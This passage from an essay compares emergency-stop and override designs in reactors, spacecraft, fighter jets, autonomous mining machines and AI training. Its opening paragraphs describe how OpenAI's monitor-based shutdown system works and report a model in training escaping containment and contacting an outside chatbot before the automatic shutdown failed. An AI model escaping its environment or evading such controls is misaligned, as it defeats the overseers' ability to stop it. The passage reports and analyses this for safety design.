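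A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A second AI model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When a job has to stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service returns.

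That last feature resembles the spring-loaded brakes on the robot arm, which clamp when the power fails. The stop has a limit that the brakes don't, though, because refusing further output prevents new decisions but doesn't by itself recall a message the model has sent or end a program it has started elsewhere. Partly for this reason, the Singapore report calls for a way to reverse an agent's actions.

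The 35 seconds also start only when a person or the monitor gives the order, so cutting the final step to 35 seconds does not help much if nobody takes it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a model in training found a way out of its restricted environment on 20 September 2026 and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and a member of staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

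OpenAI had announced a rule the previous month that addresses this delay. As eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports, a process that triggers a security alert must halt unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff don't respond, the work stops, whereas at level 6 of Inagaki's scale it would go ahead. Stopping is a sensible default for a training run, which can usually wait, but the September run shows that the rule still needs a shutdown that works. It also shows why people want a manual stop behind an automatic one, since a person stopped that run after the automatic shutdown had failed.

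### The supervisor who rarely acts

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose their skill at doing the job by hand through lack of use, yet they need more skill than normal when the automation fails, because something unusual is going on.

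Later work supports the same conclusion. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, warns that automation can cause boredom and complacency, and sometimes adds to the workload it was supposed to reduce. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it can weaken a person's ability to control AI.

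Billings's report describes two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews apparently failed to check that the aircraft was correctly set up for take-off. An automatic warning should have alerted them, but it failed both times. Engineers had introduced such warnings as a backup, but Billings suggests that crews had come to treat them as their main protection because they were usually reliable.

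Supporters of a stop button reply that these problems are a reason to give people better displays and more practice, not to take the button away. Bainbridge's own remedies included regular periods of manual control and simulator training.

The reply works best for machines that are safe when stopped. Bainbridge's worry about fading skill applies to the captain of the 747, who had to fly a damaged aircraft as soon as the autopilot disengaged, but hardly to the worker beside the robot arm, who needs to recognise danger and hit a red button. A drill would help that worker more than a simulator would help the captain, because someone who has stopped the arm a few times knows how far it coasts and whether it drops things.

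It is less convincing about attention. A better display is another device to rely on, like the take-off warnings at Detroit and Dallas. People may also fail to act even when the task is simple. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible, the button needed no training, and the passengers were not tired from hours of watching a screen.

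Some evidence from AI agents is more encouraging. The Singapore report cites evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This suggests people may learn when to step in, rather than just losing interest. It doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments, and the same report warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start granting requests without checking them.

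Practice is also limited by what trainers can foresee. Supporters want people in charge because designers cannot foresee every emergency, but trainers can't either. A drill prepares an operator for the failures the trainer expected. For other failures, the operator relies on general experience, and automation reduces the opportunities to gain it.

The reply therefore justifies having a stop button, but it doesn't show that a well-trained person with a button is enough protection. A machine that might hurt someone also needs physical guards and a way to reach a safe state when nobody responds. ISO 13850 takes roughly this position. At Waterfall, nothing else could stop the train once the pedal and the train's guard had both failed to do so.

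## The case for letting a protective action finish

A stop button helps when stopping leaves people no worse off, but stopping some protective routines halfway is worse than finishing them or never starting them. A carbon dioxide fire system, for example, puts out flames by releasing gas until it makes up roughly a third of the room's air. If someone shuts it off halfway, the fire may keep burning in a room where the air can already kill anyone who walks in. Such systems therefore sound an alarm and wait before releasing the gas, so that people can get out first.

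The person who interrupts may also be mistaken, because someone who has just walked into an emergency faces noise, alarms and missing information. They may misjudge which danger is greater, or understand it too late. Supporters of this view want engineers to decide beforehand, when they have time to think, what the machine should do, and to build it so that a hurried decision cannot easily override theirs. The nuclear industry has worked out this idea in the most detail.

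### A reactor trip, step by step

In the United States, the IEEE 603 standard sets the criteria for nuclear safety systems. It requires that once a protective action has started, whether automatically or by hand, it must continue to completion, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to check the circuit diagrams for "seal-in" features, which are latches that keep a command in force after the signal that started it has gone.

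A plant would need the latch even if nobody interfered, because a protective action often removes its own trigger. If low pressure starts a pump and the pump restores the pressure, the signal disappears. Without a latch, the pump would stop, the pressure would fall again, and the cycle would repeat.

The rule that a protective action must finish still lets automatic controls end it. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition asked whether the rule allowed a system to stop itself. The committee clarified that controlling an action, which includes ending it, differs from returning the system to normal. Automatic controls may therefore switch off a pump when a tank is full, for example, but a person has to decide that the emergency is over.

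Suppose a pipe leaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, and the pressure starts to drop. Four separate channels measure the pressure. When one reads too low, the operators get an alarm. When a second also reads too low, two circuit breakers open, either of which is enough to cut the power to the magnetic grips that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core under their own weight, and the chain reaction stops within a few seconds. The fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full-power heat, so cooling has to continue. If the pressure keeps falling, another signal starts the emergency cooling pumps.

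After a trip, the breakers stay open even if the pressure recovers. To undo the trip, operators have to reset the signal, close the breakers and then raise the rods in stages. The command to the cooling pumps is latched too. Operators can still start equipment that the automatic system has not yet called for, or get a failed pump running. IEEE 603 also allows deliberate intervention, so an operator can reset the cooling command and turn the pumps down, as the crew at Three Mile Island wrongly did in 1979. The American rule therefore gives strong protection against flickering signals and careless actions, but less against deliberate actions taken in error.

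British guidance is stricter. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, says that operators must be unable to negate a correct safety action. For the first half-hour, they should have no way to disable or moderate a working safety system while the plant's signals still call for it. But nothing should prevent them from stepping in if the system isn't working properly.

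Operators can also start the trip at any point. According to the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, an earlier standard, IEEE 279, required a manual start for each protective action as a whole, so that nobody has to start the equipment piece by piece. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* describes how both breakers at the New Jersey plant failed to open on the automatic signal on 22 and 25 February 1983, because poor maintenance had let the relays that released them wear out. The operators tripped the reactor by hand each time. Their switch also worked a second release mechanism in the breakers, which the automatic signal did not use.

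A reactor trip is an emergency stop, since it stops the reactor from producing power. Under ISO 13850, releasing the emergency stop button on a factory machine must not restart it, and the latch on the reactor's trip breakers similarly prevents an automatic restart. Supporters of a stop button and supporters of completion can therefore agree about the control rods, which shut the reactor down, but they disagree about the cooling pumps, which protect people only while running.

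### The first thirty minutes

ONR expects a power reactor to need no human help for about 30 minutes after its safety systems start. Its reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something has gone wrong, when they are under stress and have many alarms to interpret. The figure is a design rule that requires engineers to build systems large enough to last that long. If emergency cooling uses five tonnes of water a minute, for instance, the plant needs at least 150 tonnes available without anyone opening another valve. ONR admits that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of the time operators need, which would vary with the plant and the fault.

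The rule also determines which jobs designers may give to people. Suppose a fault occurs, the control room gets a clear indication one minute later, and somebody must start a pump within 50 minutes of the fault to keep the plant safe. Under ONR's method, the safety case cannot rely on the operators starting before minute 31, even if they would probably understand the problem by minute 12. If starting the pump takes ten minutes, they finish at minute 41, with nine minutes to spare. If the pump had to be running by minute 35, the designers would have to automate it or change the plant.

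Regulators start counting at different moments. ONR counts from when the operator receives the indication, while the association of western European regulators counts from the event. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for work in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant.

Operators can act before the 30 minutes are up, and sometimes should, but the plant must not depend on their doing so. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who is already at the controls, gets an unmistakable alarm and only has to stop the crane can respond in much less than 30 minutes.

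The rule covers only the faults that designers have planned for, which leaves a large gap. ONR does not apply it to severe accidents beyond those faults, where operators may have to improvise early. It asks inspectors to treat with considerable caution any claims about what operators will do in such accidents, because the operators will have met them only in exercises and perhaps in limited simulations. Both the automatic system and the operators are therefore less reliable in the most serious accidents.

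### A burn that cannot wait for Earth

A spacecraft normally responds to a serious fault by entering the safe mode described earlier, in which it stops its work and waits for commands. For a few events, engineers instead program it to keep going through a critical sequence, a set of commands that must run to completion for the mission to succeed.

On 30 June 2004 the Cassini spacecraft had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes so that Saturn's gravity could capture it. Harwood (2004), in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation*, reports that a burn of less than about 85 minutes would not have produced a usable orbit. Half a burn would have used up fuel and still let the craft fly past. Recovering from safe mode would have taken at least 48 hours, but Cassini had only seven hours to complete the burn.

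Engineers first switched off every fault monitor that the burn did not need, including the one on the radio. They even switched off monitoring of the main command computer, because the computer that steered the craft could finish the burn without it. If the steering computer detected a fault in the pointing or thrust, it would stop the engine and try to fix the problem. It would then return to the last point in the sequence known to be good, resend the commands from there and restart the burn with the second engine, which could fire within about ten minutes, while the first needed two hours to cool.

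Cassini could therefore interrupt its burn, but not abandon it. NASA ranks completing the manoeuvre in such events above the safety of the spacecraft. That makes sense for a craft with nobody aboard, since Cassini would have been little use if it had survived undamaged but drifted away from Saturn. The exception is also narrow, because Cassini had only three critical sequences in its mission, and NASA's practice does not let fault protection resume an ordinary sequence that it has terminated.

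Distance further strengthens the case for autonomy. JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick Into Planned Autopilot for July 4* describes a 35-minute engine burn at Jupiter, when signals took nearly 48 minutes to reach Earth. Controllers could not learn that the burn had begun until about 13 minutes after it was due to end.

Cassini's first engine completed the burn, so the flight did not test the restart. The team had put artificial faults into a ground simulator and found that the responses worked. Even so, the programme manager, Bob Mitchell, told Harwood that software this complex must still contain bugs. A bug in a critical sequence would be especially hard to deal with, because the sequence is designed to continue when something else goes wrong and people on Earth could not intervene in time.

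### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Auto-GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system that can take over from an unconscious fighter pilot, has only seconds to act. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which US Air Force F-16s flew into terrain while still under control, killing 24 people.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. At the last instant, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It then returns control to the pilot, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011).

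Some rough figures show how little time there is. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If its wings are already level, a steady 5g pull-up takes a little over three seconds and uses 210 metres of height. If the ground is 400 metres below, the pull-up must begin within about a second and a half, which is too little time for anyone to review the computer's decision.

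Waiting until the last instant also limits the computer's authority. The pilot makes every decision before then, including whether to fly very low, and the system intervenes only when an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

It was harder to settle whether the pilot should be able to cancel the manoeuvre. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, records that the test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed the team's attitude. One danger is that a disoriented pilot, convinced that the aircraft is the right way up when it isn't, will fight the recovery. Lockheed Martin nevertheless lists a pilot override among the system's features.

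### Limits that give way and limits that don't

Airliners have a related safeguard called flight-envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely, and the flight computers resist commands that would take it outside that range.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits: if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. On an Airbus A320 in its normal mode, the computers enforce hard limits. They prevent the bank angle from exceeding 67 degrees and the load from exceeding 2.5g with the wing flaps retracted, however far the pilot moves the stick.

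Soft limits allow a pilot to exceed them, which an emergency may justify. Wings can bear more than their stated limit, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might accept some damage to the aircraft in exchange for a tighter turn. With hard limits, the same pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to feel for the point at which the aircraft would stall or break. Hard limits probably help more pilots, since few can fly accurately beyond the flight envelope in a crisis, but they depend more heavily on the computers having accurate data on how the aircraft is flying.

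### When the argument holds

Engineers can justify making a protective action hard to interrupt if they know the hazard in advance, the machine can sense it reliably, there is little time to act, and the action is limited in what it does and how long it lasts. The case weakens quickly when any of these conditions is missing.

ONR's rule covers only planned faults because engineers cannot work out the right response to a hazard they have not foreseen. Even a well-planned response can be dangerous if the machine's sensors misread the situation. When there is plenty of time, a person can check the facts first, so there is little reason to prevent them from intervening. Without a limit on the action, the protection could become as permanent as that of Williamson's humanoids.

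The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents met only some of these conditions. Its designers intended it to prevent a known hazard, the nose rising too far. But it relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

### False triggers

Any of these systems can respond to a danger that does not exist, and making an action hard to interrupt makes such a mistake harder to correct. Engineers mainly guard against this by installing several sensors and having the system act only when enough of them agree.

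Suppose each of four channels has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm on a given occasion, and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger. A plant with one channel would suffer each error one time in a hundred. If a trip needs signals from any two of the four, a false trip requires at least two false alarms at once, which happens about once in 1,700 occasions. A missed danger requires at least three channels to fail, which happens about once in 250,000. Voting therefore reduces both errors, and it still works during repairs. The NRC notes that when operators take one channel out of service, the rule becomes two out of three.

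Those figures assume that the channels fail independently. The NRC warns that digital channels may share data or contain the same programming error, causing them all to fail together, and it wants defences that work in different ways. Sensors can share a weakness too. On an Airbus A321 in 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow froze at similar readings. The system rejected the correct reading from the third, and the envelope protection forced the nose down.

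Another remedy is to act only if the signal persists. *Fault protection techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes monitors that respond only after a set number of consecutive bad readings, so a brief disturbance has no effect. Each extra reading delays the response, though, and a diving jet has very little time. The NRC also asks for the trip point to be far enough from normal operation to make a needless trip unlikely, and far enough from unsafe conditions for the system to act in time.

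When sensor readings are inconclusive, the right default depends on which mistake would be worse. A reactor's trip system should normally shut the reactor down if the system itself fails, because a needless shutdown mainly means lost electricity generation. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, the most important requirement for Auto-GCAS is to do no harm, so it disables itself rather than acting if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. Otherwise it might pull the aircraft into the ground. The right default is less clear for emergency cooling equipment, and the NRC says that the safe choice is often to leave a pump or valve as it is.

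Spacecraft engineers have found it harder to make false alarms harmless. NASA normally requires that a fault response triggered by mistake not endanger the mission, but during critical events this is only a goal. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver* describes a Moon probe that had to brake within a 20-minute window. A false alarm could delay the burn as much as a real fault, so the engineers made it possible to disable any or all of the automatic responses. They then considered each fault, leaving some to people on the ground and automating the responses that had to be faster, such as recovery from a computer restart. The burn went ahead without any of the automatic responses.

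The engineers' last reply is that a plant must be reset manually after it trips. A plant that has tripped needlessly stays shut down until somebody has looked for the cause, so a faulty sensor cannot keep switching it on and off. The NRC applies the same principle after a power cut, when restarting the computers must not by itself move equipment out of its safe position.

Letting a protective action finish works well for a reactor, which can stay shut down for days while engineers find the faulty sensor, as long as its cooling continues. An aircraft cannot wait for a diagnosis, and the A321's pilots had to switch off part of the air-data system to regain full control. Even when pilots cannot override a limit with the flight controls, they need a way to disconnect it.

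## The case for letting work go on while people shelter

The case for letting a machine that hauls ore keep working in an emergency is that stopping it would lose hours of output without making anyone safer. People should leave a place when it becomes dangerous, and once they have gone, the machine can't hurt anyone. This differs from the case for a reactor's cooling pumps, which have to keep running because they protect people.

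The risk to people depends on whether the place is empty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a loader has a one in a thousand chance of catching fire or hitting something in any hour. Over a three-hour evacuation, the chance of an expensive accident is about 0.3 per cent. The chance of an injury is close to zero if nobody is within reach, but could be as high as 0.3 per cent if one person has stayed behind or comes back early. The owner would then be exposing that person to the risk to get three hours of ore.

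### Why miners leave and loaders stay

Underground mines often break rock with explosives, and each blast leaves toxic gas in the tunnels. The Government of Ontario's *Post-blast examinations in mines* lists carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and ammonia among the gases. Workers may not return until the gases have cleared and the air contains enough oxygen.

Carbon monoxide can quickly turn one casualty into many. The *Final Report* by MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, describes an accident in November 2013 that happened after managers failed to dispose of old explosives safely. The gas killed a miner underground and then a colleague who went in to help. The rescue attempts exposed twenty more miners, seven of whom went to hospital.

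Mines usually wait a fixed time after a blast and then check the air with portable detectors, according to *Evaluation of post-blast re-entry times based on gas monitoring of return air* (2019). The paper studied a permanent gas monitoring system in a limestone mine as an alternative. A California Department of Industrial Relations rule, *Dust, Smoke, and Gases After Primary Blasting*, forbids the main blasting during a working shift unless the ventilation carries the fumes clear of people at work.

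This waiting takes up a good part of the day. *Determining an optimal shiftwork duration by comparative analysis* (2024) used data from Cuiabá, Brazil's largest and deepest underground gold mine. With two blasts a day, effective working time was 56 to 65 per cent of the day, depending on shift length. Moraes (2024), in a thesis with the same title, calculated that blasting once a day instead of twice would add an average of 12.5 per cent to that time. But even with one blast, a mine on six-hour shifts would lose about a third of the day, so blasting accounts for only part of the loss.

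Loaders can work through some of these hours. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) describe the usual type in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. An operator in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode. It drives to the dump point, empties the bucket and returns for the next load by itself. One operator can look after several loaders, though crews at the Northparkes mine in Australia found four too tiring and settled on three.

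An operator in the control room still fills every bucket, so if the operator left, each loader would finish its trip and wait. So in most evacuated mines that keep producing, someone is still working at a safe distance. Rebecca Roper, who manages a Glencore mine with such loaders, told the trade magazine International Mining, "We don't have to worry about blast times."

Mines may keep people out because of the risk of earth tremors, as well as for blasting. At the LaRonde mine in Canada, loading also continued while areas were closed to staff because of this risk, International Mining reports.

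### What the extra hours are worth

Most published figures come from companies that sell or use the machines. One of the more detailed accounts is from Sandvik (2021), which makes the automation system at LaRonde Zone 5, another mine with the same owner. The mine can now haul ore through two shift changes a day and two weekend night shifts, which adds 48 hours of production a week. Operators can usually fit four truck trips into a shift change and 40 into a weekend night, for a total of 136 extra trips a week.

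The mine's staff say daily capacity rose by 10 per cent. The added 48 hours are more than a quarter of a week, so they are evidently less productive than normal hours, perhaps because fewer machines are running. Sandvik says machines running autonomously in otherwise idle hours moved 12 per cent of the mine's 2020 tonnage. The mine's owner gives a figure of 14 per cent in International Mining, but this appears to cover everything moved in automated mode.

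Other claims are less rigorous. A Sandvik magazine article, *We also chose Sandvik because they had the systems ready to go*, says that the Kensington mine has moved as many as 42 buckets of ore in a three-hour shift change, but the mine doesn't keep the figures needed for a proper comparison with manual loading. Driverless trucks at surface mines save time in a similar way. Skillings, a trade publication, reports a study that credits them with removing about two hours of shift-change downtime a day at the Yimin mine in China. In the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, a Rio Tinto manager estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15 per cent at the company's iron ore mines in Western Australia.

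Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who don't sell the equipment, also say that the loaders move more ore overall because they run through blasting and shift changes, even though remotely filled buckets hold less on average. They add that some mines needed several attempts to make the system work, and others gave up.

Continued work can also make people safer. At Northparkes, production no longer depended on the new shift getting underground quickly, so crews had more time to hand over properly. At the Jimblebar iron ore mine, the rate of incidents involving haul trucks fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Other improvements at the mine may have contributed, but a fall that large is hard to explain without the driverless trucks.

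The savings also give managers a reason to keep people out when something goes wrong. Pettersson and Raschperger (2024), in *Real life simulations in target environment as a means to optimize*, modelled a boulder that blocks a loading point one hour into a ten-hour shift. Sending staff in to deal with it reduced production by about 3,000 tonnes, while using a remote-controlled rock breaker reduced it by 110 tonnes. Pettersson works for Epiroc, which sells mining machines.

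The comparison overstates the rock breaker's advantage. In the model, when staff go in, one loader is out of production for the remaining eight hours and 56 minutes of the shift. At about 340 tonnes an hour, that accounts for the whole loss. The remote breaker finishes the job in 40 minutes. If staff could clear the boulder and leave within two hours, the loss would be nearer 700 tonnes. That is still a good reason to buy the breaker, but a much weaker reason to hesitate to let people in.

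### Keeping people and machines apart

Underground mines generally close a tunnel to all people and other vehicles while an autonomous loader is using it. In the simulated mine, changing the safety system's boundaries to let staff into one tunnel takes four minutes, and the other five loaders then go back to work. The staff's safety depends on somebody drawing the new boundary correctly.

Surface mines more often let people in under supervision. The BBC's reporter visited a gated zone at Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine, where more than 50 driverless trucks work. Before entering, the people in the reporter's vehicle logged on to a tracking system, and a controller confirmed by radio that the vehicle showed up on it. The system then put a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks slow down or stop to keep clear of it. The trucks also carry lasers and radar. A screen in the cab shows each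 truck's upcoming route, and every vehicle has a red button that can stop the system. A robotaxi's owner cannot fence off city roads the way a mine can fence off its own.

Even a fenced zone is seldom empty for long. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) notes that people still go in to inspect, maintain and repair machines and to look after the roads. The guideline also warns that removing operators created new risks for the maintenance workers who have to approach the machines.

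Burgess-Limerick and colleagues collected several cases in which people and machines were not kept apart. Machines have started up in a closed underground area while people were at another working face inside it. Driverless trucks have entered places where people were working because someone in a light vehicle forgot to lock the area on the system. In another case, a driver crossed an intersection less than ten metres in front of a driverless truck that had braked. The driver probably trusted it to stop, but on a wet road it might have skidded, as other driverless trucks have.

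A collision in May 2019 at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, shows that a production routine can endanger people when its area is not empty. A semi-autonomous bulldozer was reversing for its next push when a manned excavator moved into its path. The bulldozer shoved the excavator about a metre and a half into the base of a rock face, then hit it several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed position. It stopped after about 14 seconds, when it lost traction and the control system registered a fault. The remote operator was supervising three bulldozers and dealing with a fault on another one. The excavator's driver was unhurt.

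The mine later gave excavator drivers a control that stops all the bulldozers, according to Mining Monthly. It also fitted a warning system that sounds an alarm when a bulldozer comes close and stops the bulldozer if it comes closer. These changes let the driver in danger stop the machines, and that driver is more likely to notice the danger in time than someone watching three machines on screens.

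### Lightning, a fire and two moving trucks

In January 2018 lightning struck an unloaded driverless truck as it climbed a ramp at a Western Australian mine. Heat broke down the material of the front right tyre, which exploded and wrecked the deck, the engine and the empty cab. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Autonomous truck significantly damaged by lightning strike* reports that no workers were injured and that people stayed out of an exclusion zone until the area was safe to inspect, but it doesn't give anyone's location at the time. It also reports that the mine had failed to identify the hazards of lightning, such as the danger of working when a strike was likely.

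Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that automation prevented a serious accident here, since a manned truck would have had a driver in the cab. They are right about the driver, but they quote an incident summary in which a nearby worker saw the tyre explode, and WorkSafe Western Australia's *Hazard of lightning strikes on haul trucks* (2026) warns that debris can travel up to 300 metres. Without knowing how far away that worker stood, nobody can tell whether the danger area was empty.

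Stopping the truck would not have protected it, because lightning also strikes parked vehicles. The bulletin does advise mines to review how close trucks are parked to workers and buildings during a storm. A tyre may explode up to 24 hours after a strike, so a crew that leaves shelter when the thunder stops could walk up to a truck with a tyre that is still heating inside.

A remote-controlled automated loader caught fire in an underground metals mine in New South Wales in early 2024. NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 9 February 2024* (2024) says the fire suppression system started but did not put the fire out. The mine accounted for everyone in refuge chambers, which are sealed underground shelters, and let the fire burn out.

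It is unclear from the summary what caused the fire, whether the loader was working when it started, or where people were at the time, so we can't conclude that continued production endangered anyone. The incident does support part of the argument for remote machines, because with everybody accounted for, nobody had to risk their life for a loader. But the fire also sent people into shelter, or at least kept them there. A machine that keeps working during one emergency can cause another, and smoke from an underground fire spreads beyond the machine's zone.

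On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at a Western Australian mine, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had lost contact and could not resume on their own, so two operators went to drive them away manually. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* explains that the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system was keeping the trucks outside those vehicles' safety bubbles.

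Staff then began deactivating the vehicles that had dropped off the network. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble disappeared and no longer kept the trucks stopped. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

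The trucks had not malfunctioned. They were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold, but needed to be in "suspended" mode before the operators approached. The operators did not notice the lights on the trucks that showed the mode. WorkSafe adds that earlier communication problems may have made staff less alert, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

### When nobody can send orders

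The case for continued work is clearest on Mars, where there is nobody to injure. When the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, engineers pause commands and the spacecraft there follow instructions sent in advance. In 2021, NASA gave them simple commands to last a few weeks. NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* describes how, in 2017, orbiters kept observing and transmitting data while rovers took measurements but did not drive. NASA says the Ingenuity helicopter stayed on the ground during the 2023 pause. An orbiter can follow its usual path without help, but a rover that drove into soft sand would have to stay there until commands resumed.

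Even so, engineers can't help a spacecraft in trouble during a break in communication. MAVEN, an orbiter, had stopped responding before the latest break, and NASA could not resume its attempts to contact it until the break ended in January 2026 (NASA, 2026). Engineers accept this limitation because the break is predictable and has a known end, which is rarely true of an emergency at a mine.

A drone that loses its control link is a harder case, because there may be people underneath it. Under the older PX4 default, it would continue its mission. Suppose a drone is surveying flood damage six minutes from home, with 20 minutes of battery and four minutes of work left. If it finishes the survey and then returns, it will be out of contact for ten minutes and land with ten minutes of battery left. If it turns back at once, it will be out of contact for six minutes. It could also hover for up to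 14 minutes, minus any reserve needed for wind, while waiting for the link to return.

Finishing the survey is sensible over an empty flood plain, since it adds only four minutes and saves a second flight. If a rescue helicopter might arrive, those four minutes could matter a great deal, because nobody could move the drone out of the way. Losing the link doesn't indicate whether the area is clear. Whoever sets the drone's response to a lost link therefore has to know what will be underneath and nearby, or choose a response that is safe when people are there.

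### Going back in

Mars also differs from a mine in that nobody goes back to it afterwards. Miners have to return to the tunnels where machines have been working. The argument for continued production is weakest when they do, because it depends on nobody being within reach of the machines.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, defines a machine as being in a safe state, whether running or shut down, if a hazardous event is unlikely should autonomous activity continue. This definition suits production because a loader hauling ore through an empty tunnel is in a safe state. If a miner enters the tunnel, the loader is no longer in a safe state, even though the machine itself hasn't changed.

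An obvious remedy is to prevent machines from resuming by themselves. In February 2019, another driverless truck in Western Australia stopped while reversing because it had lost its wireless connection. According to a news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, when the signal returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it. The consequences could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been there instead.

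A ban on all automatic restarts would also create dangers. Networks drop out often. Pettersson and Raschperger allow for 96 seconds of such stops an hour in a system of six loaders, which reduces output by about 400 tonnes in a ten-hour shift. If somebody had to walk to the loader after every dropout, more people would go into the tunnels, and more often. Restarting from the control room avoids the walk, but the Western Australian code lists this as a risk when the person restarting the machine cannot see the situation.

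A better rule would depend on whether the area has stayed closed. If the barriers have not opened since the loader stopped, the loader can reasonably resume after a short dropout. Once somebody has gone through a barrier, or a controller has sent a crew to recover a machine, the loader should stay stopped until a person has accounted for everyone and given a new order to start. Under this rule, the two trucks in the 2019 near miss would have stayed still when the last bubble disappeared. The code's reporting requirements reflect similar priorities. A mine must report a machine that starts without the all-clear or fails to stop when told to, but it does not have to report one that fails to start.

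Anyone working on a machine needs more protection than a rule in its software. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet on collisions involving autonomous equipment, includes "effective isolation, energy dissipation and verification" among the critical controls. Isolation means cutting off the machine's power, typically at a switch that the worker locks and holds the key to. Dissipation releases stored energy, such as the hydraulic pressure that holds up a bucket. Verification means checking that these steps worked, for example by trying to start the machine.

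The drawback is that the switch is on the machine, so a worker has to approach while the machine can still move. The controller therefore needs to suspend it from a distance first, and the worker needs proof that this has happened. A machine can be still without being suspended, as the two operators discovered, and a lost connection isn't proof either. The machine should send a signal that it is disabled and turn on a light when it is safe to approach. If the light went out to show safety instead, a worker could mistake a failed bulb for the safe signal.

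Returning a machine to service needs the same care. In October 2018 a worker restarted a stalled driverless truck and drove it manually up a ramp before its tracking system had begun to broadcast its position. The truck collided with another that was passing. The driver had no indication in the cab that the position was not yet being broadcast. A simple interlock could have kept the truck from moving until the control system was receiving its position.

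These steps take time, which a rescue team may not have. The Western Australian code calls for emergency procedures that can isolate all or part of an autonomous area and shut down its mobile equipment. The rescue team should understand the system before going in, and someone from the autonomous mining team should brief them and may need to escort them. A mine that lets loaders run while people shelter must be able to shut them down from outside the area and confirm that every machine has stopped, because rescuers on their way to a casualty cannot take the time to lock out each loader.

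## The case for shifting authority with the situation

Mine operators can decide in advance when loaders run and when people go in. On a road, the driver may be the better judge at one moment and the car's computer two seconds later, so any fixed rule about final authority will sometimes favour the wrong one. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes take control on its own initiative. They accept that people should usually be in charge, but dispute the principle of human-centred automation that people must always have final authority. People get distracted, misread situations and run out of time, and a machine that has detected this could intervene.

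### What a machine may do without permission

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table follows the version in Inagaki (2005), *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, which includes an extra level, 6.5.

| Level | What the computer does | Can the person prevent the action? |
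|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a shortlist or one suggestion | The person decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes, by not approving |
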